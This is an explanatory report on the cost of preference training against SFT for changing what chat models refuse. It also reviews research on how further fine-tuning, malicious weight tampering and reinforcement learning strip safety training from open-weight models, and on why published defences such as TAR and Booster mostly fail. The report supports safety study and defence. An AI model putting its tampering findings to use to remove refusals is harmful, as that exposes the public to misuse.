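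The change may have had side effects. Microsoft found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a Chinese-language maths test, while MAI-DS-R1 did especially well on it. DeepSeek-R1 generated the training answers for MAI-DS-R1, whereas Perplexity drew on several sources for R1 1776, so the result fits the earlier evidence that a model forgets less when it trains on answers close to its own. But the two datasets also differed in size and content, and a single test can't establish the cause. Microsoft rated the answers from MAI-DS-R1 as more relevant, too.

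Nous Research wanted Hermes 4 to be a general assistant that refuses less and follows the user's instructions more closely. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on about 5 million examples containing 19 billion tokens. The team used about a thousand automatic checkers to select correct reasoning for part of this data, but the report describes no preference training or reinforcement learning of the model itself.

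RefusalBench has 166 prompts that leading models often refuse, divided into 32 categories. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories (harm to children, human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm) where the model earns points for refusing. Hermes 4 405B scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it didn't. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7. The combined score doesn't show how often Hermes 4 refused in those three categories.

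Hermes 4 shows that SFT can produce a model that refuses much less often, but it is weaker evidence about re-aligning a finished chat model with little training. Its five million training examples amount to a new post-training programme. The smallest Hermes 4 model also started from the base version of Qwen3 14B, so its score of 74.3, against 42.2 for the Qwen chat model, compares two kinds of post-training rather than measuring the effect of re-aligning a chat model. The Hermes model was also worse at following precise instructions, scoring 74.8 against 91.6 on a standard test.

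Teknium and colleagues report a much narrower use of SFT. On a coding test, their 14-billion-parameter model often kept reasoning until it reached its length limit. They had the model write reasoning traces, inserted an end-of-reasoning marker after 30,000 tokens, and trained it only on that marker and the end-of-answer marker. The share of coding answers that reached the limit fell from 60% to 0.1%, and the model's coding score rose from 28.6 to 42.5. Its scores on three other reasoning tests changed by less than three points. Refusals are harder to train because the model has to judge which requests to refuse, but training on the model's own text, and only on the tokens that need to change, might limit side effects there too.

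## What preference training costs

Preference training needs more memory, more computing time and more decisions about data than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a model with 8 billion parameters and short answers, the extra computing may cost less than an engineer's time. Long reasoning and repeated trial runs can make computing the largest expense.

### How many models fit in memory

Training a model takes about eight times as much memory as storing it. A frozen copy usually needs 2 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB for 8 billion parameters. Standard full training keeps four 4-byte numbers for every parameter: the weight, its gradient, and two running averages that the optimiser uses to choose the size of each update. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for the same model. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same accounting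 for Qwen3.5-4B and gives 8.68 GiB for the weights alone and 69.44 GiB for full training (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB).

The table applies this to the four main methods, assuming that every copy has 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Trained copies | Frozen copies | Full training | With low-rank adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | 128 GB | 18 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB | 18 GB |
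| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 GB | 34 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 288 GB | 51 GB |

These figures are minimums. They leave out activations, the intermediate results of each training step, which grow with the length and number of the answers. They also leave out any extra copy of the policy used to generate answers.

The value model adds the most memory because it has to be trained too. Removing it cuts memory use by 44%, from 288 GB with PPO to 160 GB with GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, also puts the reduction at close to half. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that some developers still use a value model because it can identify more precisely which tokens earned the reward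 and makes the updates less noisy.

Some of the frozen models are optional. A run without a KL penalty needs no reference model, and a program that checks answers can replace the reward model. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the reference model's probabilities can be computed before training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tülu 3*, storing the probabilities and then removing the reference model from memory. They also processed the chosen and rejected answers separately, which reduced peak memory use further. GRPO can't compute the reference probabilities in advance because the policy keeps writing new answers during training.

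A real run can far exceed these minimums. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason in Cantonese. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. SFT fitted on 16 GPUs with 94 GB each. DPO ran out of memory on the same number, partly because some GPUs received more tokens than others, and the team had to wait for a day when 32 were free.

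Low-rank adapters reduce memory use by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. For Qwen3.5-4B, *Cooperative Coevolution* estimates that memory use falls from 69.44 GiB to 18.55 GiB, of which 17.36 GiB is the frozen model at 4 bytes per parameter. The table above assumes 2 bytes per frozen parameter and about 100 million adapter parameters, which need 1.6 GB. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so the same copy can serve as both policy and reference. This is why DPO needs no more memory than SFT in the last column. With adapters, even GRPO with a reward model in principle fits on one 80 GB GPU if the answers are short.

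### What developers have spent

The table below converts published run times into GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) and prices them at $2 each, the rate *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses for an NVIDIA H100. The Tülu 3 figures are from 2024 and are too old to guide current practice.

| Run | Model size | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, DPO | 8 billion | 80 | $160 |
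| Tülu 3, DPO | 70 billion | 1,216 | $2,432 |
| Tülu 3, reward model | 8 billion | 72 | $144 |
| Tülu 3, reinforcement learning | 8 billion | 520 | $1,040 |
| Tülu 3, reinforcement learning | 70 billion | 2,880 | $5,760 |
| Olmo 3, SFT with four learning rates | 32 billion | 36,864 | about $74,000 |
| Olmo 3.1, additional reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 112,896 | about $226,000 |

Training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO took 10 hours on 8 GPUs, and training a 70-billion-parameter model took 19 hours on 64 GPUs. In a separate comparison, Lambert and colleagues ran PPO and DPO on the same prompts. PPO took about 28 hours on two servers and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much server time. Its average score was slightly lower. They had not tuned the reward model, so PPO might have done better with more work, which would also have cost money.

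All post-training for the first Olmo 3 reasoning model took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. That is at most about 221,000 GPU-hours, or $442,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The real figure is lower because some jobs used only part of the cluster. The DPO jobs, for example, ran on 64 GPUs each. To produce Olmo 3.1, the team continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

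How much compute reinforcement learning takes relative to SFT depends on how much of each a developer chooses to do, so there is no standard multiple. Cheng and colleagues used 1,697 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for their two models, six times the 283 they used on SFT and DPO combined. For a model of about 32 billion parameters, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, report roughly 17,205 GPU-hours of SFT but only 763 for the released reinforcement learning run. Their SFT was a curriculum of several stages, while the released model came from step 40 of its reinforcement learning run. The figures also leave out discarded runs, retries and experiments.

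The gains from preference training are not proportional to the compute it uses. On a Cantonese benchmark, SFT cut the smaller CantoneseLLM model's average from 69.5 to 49.0, largely because the model stopped writing out its reasoning. DPO restored 10.2 points for 14 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning restored another 3.6 for 441. With the larger model, reinforcement learning added more than DPO, at 9.0 points for 1,256 GPU-hours compared with 2.3 for 115. Reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models reason in Cantonese, which the benchmark's multiple-choice questions don't test.

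All these runs trained general skills, such as maths, coding and following instructions. Re-aligning a model's refusals is a narrower task, and the STAR-1 safety set that Jia and colleagues used has only about 1,000 prompts. They don't report their computing time, so the cost of their safety gain has to be estimated from other runs.

### Why generating answers takes so long

A language model can score a finished answer in one pass, because all the tokens are already there. To write an answer, it needs a separate pass for each token, one after another. Besta and colleagues identify this sequential generation as the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO on a fixed dataset avoid it during training, although somebody has to generate the dataset first.

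In the main reinforcement learning stage of CantoneseLLM v2, generation took 81% of each step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384, and the rest of the batch had to wait for them. In an earlier stage on school arithmetic, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one.

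The two stages show how strongly answer length affects the compute needed. The arithmetic stage for the smaller model used 11 GPU-hours to produce and train on 19,200 answers, or about 2 GPU-seconds per answer. The main stage used 430 GPU-hours for 76,800 answers, or about 20 GPU-seconds each. Refusals are usually short, so training an ordinary chat model on them should take closer to 2 GPU-seconds per answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it refuses, which pushes the figure towards 20.

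Some of this generation is wasted, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. Before the main training stage, Cheng and colleagues sampled answers to about 13,000 prompts and found that the model never solved 28% of them and always solved another 18%. Removing these prompts cut generation by 46% without losing useful training. A trainer working on refusals could likewise remove prompts that the model always or never refuses, as long as the reward only records whether the model refused. But the prompts it never refuses may matter most, and they need demonstrations instead.

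Generation and training can also run at the same time. Lambert and colleagues assigned some GPUs to generation and others to training, so that neither group waited for the other. The policy therefore trained on answers from a slightly older version of itself. This delay is probably harmless, since slightly outdated samples worked almost as well as fresh ones in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

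### Data and labels

The comparisons for preference training can come from public data, human annotators, an AI judge or a ready-made reward model.

A small team may not need to collect its own preference pairs, because public sets of safety preferences such as BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF already exist. Nguyen and colleagues drew 11,179 examples with rejected answers from BeaverTails. But public pairs reflect the policy of the people who labelled them, and a dataset's licence can differ from the model's, so a company has to check both before it trains a commercial product.

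More preference pairs help mainly when they add new prompts. Lambert and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 pairs, and results improved as they added different prompts. When they expanded a public dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming more pairs from the same prompts, average performance hardly changed. For re-alignment, it is probably better to spend a limited budget on more kinds of borderline request than on more answers to each one.

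AI judges make large-scale labelling affordable, and the most expensive judge may not be necessary. In the same project, five judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts and answers, and models trained with DPO on each judge's labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. The downloadable Llama 3.1 405B came within 0.1 points of GPT-4o, the best of the five. Safety scores ranged from 61.6 to 62.8. But these labels covered general helpfulness and honesty, and the earlier experiment by Lyu and Rahmani showed that AI labellers can disagree substantially about when to refuse.

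Cheng and colleagues had no money for human preference labels, so they sampled four answers to each of 60,850 prompts and had Gemini 3.5 Flash score them. After filtering, the 243,400 scores yielded 12,204 usable preference pairs for the smaller model, or about 20 scores per pair.

The planned shortcut was to request two of the four answers with an instruction to be extremely detailed and assume that these would be better, but the judge preferred the plain answer on 54% of prompts and the detailed one on 20%. The selection rule caused a different problem because it required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. The larger model followed an instruction to reply with a single letter 99% of the time before SFT, 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. A similar oversight in safety data could teach a model that long refusals are better than short ones.

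People still have to write the policy and check a sample of the labels. This can be a small job. OpenAI, for example, needed only a few hundred hand-labelled answers for its rule-based rewards.

A ready-made reward model removes most of the labelling. Jia and colleagues downloaded Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers curated its preference data using both human and AI work. Training a reward model of this size took the Tülu 3 team 72 GPU-hours, so downloading one saves little computing. The user still has to spend some time checking whether the reward model's standard for refusals matches their own.

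### The runs that never ship

In the textbook, Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final few runs. The Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters before reaching the final version. With a new base model, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range, searching again around the best, and then repeating the best settings with different random seeds.

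Reinforcement learning can fail in more ways, and the reward score may not show it. Cheng and colleagues used about 775 GPU-hours on three failed attempts at the main stage for their larger model, and 1,223 on the attempt that worked. The first failure reached a higher validation reward than any later run, so a team that watched only the reward would have kept that model. But the variety of its outputs, measured as entropy, had fallen by 82%, and the updates had become unstable.

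A successful training run can still damage behavior that the reward doesn't measure. Raj and colleagues rewarded correct answers but not the use of the requested language. After reinforcement learning, their model answered in English on 91.7% of the questions in one set of Indian-language reading tests, up from 8.7%. In a separate experiment, their model lost abilities when they trained it against an AI judge, and they had to use an earlier version as a teacher to restore most of them. Finding and repairing such side effects is part of the work of using a reward model, and it is hard to estimate in advance.

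Noise in test scores makes all of this slower. Lambert reports that scores from repeated tests of the same model had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a science test, but only 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Over-refusal tests are noisy too because they are small. If a model refuses 20% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance. Lambert treats a drop of 10 to 20 points on a usually stable test such as MMLU, however, as a sign that the training setup is broken.

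### A budget for one 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a small team wants to change what a finished chat model refuses. The model answers without long reasoning, and the team rents H100s at $2 an hour. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- **SFT:** Another downloaded model writes 5,000 demonstrations at 1 GPU-second each. Each demonstration has 500 tokens, and training goes through them three times at the speed of the smaller CantoneseLLM model, about 10 million tokens per GPU-hour.
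- **DPO:** The model writes four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, also at 1 GPU-second per answer. A downloaded reward model scores them in 1 GPU-hour, and half the prompts yield a usable pair. Training goes through the 5,000 pairs once at 4.3 GPU-seconds per pair, the CantoneseLLM rate. Tülu 3 needed only about 1.1.
- **Reinforcement learning:** The model writes eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts and goes through the prompts twice, which makes 80,000 answers. Each takes 3 GPU-seconds, of which 2 come from the arithmetic stage of CantoneseLLM v2 and 1 is an allowance for the reward model.
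- **Testing:** Each finished model answers 3,000 test prompts at 1 GPU-second each.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 1.4 GPU-hours | 12.1 | None |
| Training | 0.8 | 6.0 | 66.7 |
| Testing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total for one run | 3.0 | 18.9 | 67.5 |
| Cost of one run | $6 | $38 | $135 |
| Development at 10 times one run | $60 | $380 | $1,350 |
| Development at 100 times one run | $600 | $3,800 | $13,500 |

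Reinforcement learning costs more than 20 times as much as SFT here, but one run is still cheap and would take a little over eight hours on an eight-GPU server. In the SFT column, testing costs as much as training, so a team that tests thoroughly will spend more on testing than on training. Developing the DPO version should cost less than the figures shown, because the team can reuse the same preference pairs in many runs.

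The comparison changes when labour is included. Suppose an engineer costs $3,000 a week and needs one week for SFT, two for DPO and four for reinforcement learning. Suppose each method also needs 25 hours of human checking at $40 an hour, enough to spend three minutes on each of 500 examples. If computing for development costs 10 times as much as one run, the totals are about $4,100 for SFT, $7,400 for DPO and $14,400 for reinforcement learning. The staffing figures are guesses, but computing would still be a small part of each total even if they were double the true figures. If computing for development costs 100 times as much as one run, the reinforcement learning total rises to $26,500, about half of it for computing.

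Reinforcement learning costs more for a reasoning model because its answers are longer. At 20 GPU-seconds per answer, plus the same reward-model allowance as before, the 80,000 answers take 467 GPU-hours, or about $930. Development, at 10 times that, costs $9,300. DPO and SFT would also cost more, but they need far fewer answers. If the model almost never refuses, the team should add a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. A run costs $6, much less than sampling thousands of answers in the hope that a few are refusals.

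## How easily further fine-tuning undoes safety training

Whoever re-aligns an open-weight model cannot stop others from training it further. That training can weaken the model's refusals, whether it is meant to remove them or only to teach the model to answer questions about insurance policies. No published defence reliably prevents this.

### Harmful and ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested both on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely removed the models' refusals, even for harmful instructions unlike those in the training data. This took far less data than the developers had used to train the models to refuse.

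Ordinary training data weakened refusals too, though less. This result is the bigger problem for honest users, who have no reason to look for the damage. Qi and colleagues give the example of a developer who turns a chat model into a tutor for high school students. If the developer trusts the original safety training and doesn't repeat the safety tests, nobody may notice that the tutor now answers harmful questions.

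Researchers have suggested two possible reasons why further fine-tuning undoes safety training. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else. Or being helpful may conflict with being harmless, so that training the model to answer every question makes it less likely to refuse any.

A later experiment helps distinguish between these explanations. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets that contained no safety questions. Harmfulness, measured as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled, rose substantially in every case, and longer training never brought it back down.

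They then had the Llama model write its own answers to the same questions and trained it on those. Harmfulness rose much less, and with one of the question sets it even fell at first. Both versions trained the model to answer ordinary questions, so if a conflict between helpfulness and safety were the cause, both should have done damage. The result fits the forgetting explanation better and agrees with the earlier evidence that models forget less when they train on their own answers. Training this way isn't much of a remedy by itself, since a model learns little new from its own unfiltered answers.

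Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the base versions. Base models often fail to answer harmful requests because they are bad at following instructions in general. If the experiments used those versions, fine-tuning may have made them more harmful partly by teaching them to follow instructions, not only by removing refusals.

### Unstable measurements

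The same study found that fine-tuning makes safety harder to measure. Across five runs of the test on the same model, the score generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. In one run, a fine-tuned Llama model responded to a request for abuse of Asian students by telling the user to be ashamed, but in another it wrote the abuse.

Repeating the same fine-tuning run can give different results by chance. Fraser and colleagues did each run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82. For comparison, reinforcement learning beat the best SFT run by 0.07 in the experiments of Jia and colleagues. Those experiments used a different test and different models, so the noise may have been smaller, but a gap of that size between single runs is weak evidence that one method is safer.

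A count of fulfilled requests also doesn't measure how bad the answers are. For hate speech requests, the researchers scored the toxicity of the answers the models gave. Fine-tuning made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average and more variable in toxicity. The Llama model fulfilled more requests after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers changed little.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's interface. Its harmfulness score fell, probably because OpenAI adds protections during or after customers' fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights doesn't get those protections.

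### Twenty-one models and no exceptions

Tests of deliberate tampering used to differ so much in their methods that nobody could compare their results. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied one procedure to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It tested nine kinds of tampering, from ordinary fine-tuning that goes wrong to malicious changes to a model's weights or internal activity. For each kind, it searched for the settings that made the model most harmful, as measured by StrongREJECT on a scale from 0 to 1.

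The researchers counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could pick models that agree to everything but can do very little. For example, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone.

Even with the limit, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for every model. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised harmfulness with little loss of ability, although malicious tampering raised harmfulness much more.

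The scores depend partly on which test is used. After tampering, changes in StrongREJECT scores correlated only moderately with changes on three other safety tests (0.54 to 0.71). MMLU-Pro seems to be a reasonable stand-in for general ability, because when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on four other ability tests usually did too.

In preliminary tests, larger models were no more resistant to malicious fine-tuning. After one kind, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 on StrongREJECT and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart scored 0.81, while Llama 3 70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart scored 0.83. After another kind, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. StrongREJECT also grades the quality of an answer, so a larger model may score higher because it knows more and not because its refusals are weaker. That extra knowledge could still make its answers more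 useful for misuse.

### How published defences performed

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to make its refusals resist tampering. Some methods simulate tampering during safety training and teach the model to stay safe despite it. Others disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers.

Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama 3 8B-Instruct, using weights that the defences' developers had released. The TAR defence helped most, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. But before tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 points of that 27-point gap came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

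This drop in ability also makes the safety gain hard to interpret, since it lowers the StrongREJECT score by itself. The limit on lost ability doesn't correct for this, because it compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering.

The researchers then applied seven defences to three models. Four left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness reached at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

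Defences did better against a much milder form of harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against it, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. On the Llama 3 8B base model, Booster reduced the score only to 0.41, from the same 0.56. Against full-strength tampering, every version of the defences they tuned this way still ended at 0.82 or higher. A defence may therefore be worth having against accidents and half-hearted attempts, though the test was favourable because the researchers had tuned the defences against the same mild tampering.

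Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to far more fine-tuning than independent testers can confirm. They suggest that the inventors train their models against too narrow a range of tampering. In their view, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them more laborious.

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. A small amount of fine-tuning can reverse unlearning too, according to *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). *Second Key Update* describes methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature overall.

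### Why safety training springs back

Further fine-tuning can easily undo safety training partly because the training is shallow and mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A more general explanation is that developers pretrain a model on trillions of tokens but align it on a tiny fraction of that. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the larger dataset influences the model more strongly, an effect they call elasticity.

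Their argument rests on the link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text, so they treat training as compressing several datasets with one model of limited size. When someone adds a little new data, the model has to give up some of its fit to the old data. Giving up fit on a small dataset costs less overall than giving up the same amount on a large one. For pretraining data D₁ and alignment data D₂, they derive a relation of roughly this form:

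size of D₁ × change in KL divergence from D₁ ≈ size of D₂ × change in KL divergence from D₂

Further training shifts a model much more from its small alignment dataset than from its large pretraining dataset. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, because a pull puts equal force on both and stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and aligns it on 100 million. The pretraining data is 100,000 times larger, so further training that shifts the model by 0.00001 from the pretraining data would shift it by about 1 from the alignment data.

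Ji and colleagues looked for two effects. The first, which they call resistance, is that a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than it moves away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on general instructions, truthful answers or safe replies, and saved three snapshots of each model along the way. They then trained earlier snapshots on answers written by later ones, and vice versa.

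The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but the differences were often tiny, ranging from 0.0007 to 0.043 for safe replies. The loss also depends on how predictable the training text is, so it may have been lower only because earlier snapshots wrote more predictable answers.

The second effect, rebound, is better supported. The researchers trained Llama 2-7B and Gemma 2B on different amounts of safe data, then on unsafe data. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Models trained on more safe data started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. Starting out safer gave them more safety to lose, but wouldn't by itself make them end up less safe. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

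The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in later pretraining snapshots of TinyLlama. If this holds more widely, adding more demonstrations of the same kind won't make a re-aligned model more durable, and the problem will get worse as developers build larger models. But these models are small by current standards, and cost prevented the researchers from tracking elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

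Training on unsafe data is also a poor test of whether a model reverts towards its pretrained state, because the data itself pushes the model towards unsafe answers. Ordinary data is a fairer test. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of elasticity to single training examples. They reasoned that some harmless examples conflict with what the model learned in alignment and so produce large gradients. Training two chat models on those examples left them closer to their pretrained versions, and further from their aligned ones, than training on examples with medium gradients.

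They used this to protect safety during ordinary fine-tuning, keeping only the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients were nearest the middle. They then fine-tuned each of three chat models on four ordinary tasks in sequence. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the stages of training.

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
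| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The comparison with a random fifth of the examples is important because it shows how much of the benefit comes simply from training on less data. This accounts for about a fifth of the benefit for Qwen2.5-7B, but nearly half for the other two models. Performance on the new tasks was about as good as with all the examples, or better. The method needs no safety data, but it increases computation by about 51%. A KL penalty for moving away from the aligned model did surprisingly little, leaving Qwen2.5-7B with an attack success rate of 33.5%.

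The evidence that examples with large gradients pull a model back towards pretraining is weaker than the evidence that leaving them out helps. Bach and colleagues compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. In the last layer, larger gradients pointed somewhat more towards the pretrained weights, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.41. The effect appeared in different parts of that layer in Qwen and Llama, and there was no effect in the middle layers.

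Another weakness of the theory is that it treats the model as if it had trained on all the data at once, so the order of training has no effect. In practice, developers train in stages, and a more recent experiment shows that the order can matter a great deal.

### Does preference training last longer?

If preference training changed a model more deeply than SFT, its effects might survive more fine-tuning. TamperBench allows a rough check because it includes both base models and their post-trained versions. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version. The other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. For the 4B models, the gap in worst-case harmfulness was smaller, with scores of 0.85 for the post-trained version and 0.89 for the base.

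The post-trained Llama 3 models, by contrast, usually ended up slightly more harmful than the base versions, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. They refused harmful requests about as often as the base models did, but when they complied, they wrote better answers, because post-training had made them more competent assistants.

TamperBench gives no consistent sign that post-training makes refusals more likely to survive further fine-tuning. It also can't isolate the effect of preference training, because post-training usually combines preference training with SFT, and Hossain and colleagues list the details of Qwen's alignment training as unknown.

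Preference training can also remove refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took an early snapshot of the open model OLMo 2 1B and made copies that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. They trained one copy on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all the copies identical SFT, which taught them to refuse, followed by DPO on general preference pairs.

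After SFT, the web and safety copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following. DPO then removed many refusals from both, but more from the web copy. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell during DPO.

| Test | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
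| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The preference pairs were about general helpfulness, not safety. Adding refusals by SFT and then using DPO to improve a model's general quality could unintentionally remove many of those refusals, so refusal tests belong after the last stage of training. Adding preference pairs about refusals to the DPO data might also help, though this experiment didn't test this.

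Reinforcement learning had the same side effect. The researchers used GRPO to train both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and by 6.1 in the safety copy. This qualifies the earlier finding that GRPO causes little forgetting. A run can preserve benchmark scores and still reduce refusals, at least in a 1-billion-parameter model, even with the KL penalty that Lu and colleagues used.

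They also tested whether the safety text had to come last by training two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO cut refusals on AdvBench by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first, and the other two tests showed the same pattern. Both copies were trained on the same amount of each kind of text, so elasticity can't explain the difference if it depends only on dataset size.

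However, the same amount of safety text had less effect on a model that had already been trained on more data. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the model's training data by that point, and they reduced the loss of refusals by about 9 points. In a snapshot already trained on 4 trillion tokens, the same amount made a difference of only about half a point. If the share is what counts, that snapshot would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text, and Lu and colleagues had only 219 million distinct tokens.

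The copy whose training ended with safety text refused more harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled them, and it scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier rated the two copies' answers as similarly harmful.

A malicious trainer can use reinforcement learning to undo safety training. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies as showing that reinforcement learning with a harmful reward can compromise safety more severely than harmful supervised fine-tuning.

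None of this settles whether refusals taught by preference training outlast those taught by SFT. A proper test would be to train one copy of a model with SFT and another with preference training until they refuse equally often, then give both the same further fine-tuning and compare how many refusals each loses. The further fine-tuning is necessary because, as Lu and colleagues show, models that look the same on every test beforehand can respond very differently to the same training.

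### What may last

Refusals are fragile partly because the weights still contain the knowledge the model refuses to share. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, neither removing its refusals nor returning it to its pretrained state would supply that knowledge. Someone would have to teach it the subject. Developers can try to keep a model from learning such things by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

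Results from filtering training data are mixed so far. Casper and colleagues review studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats and made them more resistant to later fine-tuning. In another case, researchers found that a version of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reasons are hard to establish because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it.

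Filtering seems to work best when a harmful task depends on a whole field of knowledge. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as toxicity or failing to refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering may prevent a model from helping with weapons development but is less likely to stop it from producing offensive text. A model can learn insults from almost any source, and much of what it needs to write a threatening letter is ordinary English.

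Filtering also has practical problems. One method took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it threw out many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until after a long, expensive training run. Some dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. For example, people who defend computer systems need to understand how attackers break into them.

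Even a successful filter doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when its prompt included a text containing the answer. Models that search the web might find such texts themselves. It is unclear how much this would help with complicated tasks, where an expert knows what to look for and a novice may not.

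Most people who re-align a model can't filter its pretraining data, because the developer chose that data before releasing the model. They can restore the model's refusals, but doing so leaves the knowledge it gained in pretraining unchanged.

A developer can instead assume that someone will remove the safeguards and test what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk in those fields. It might have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision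 to release the weights.

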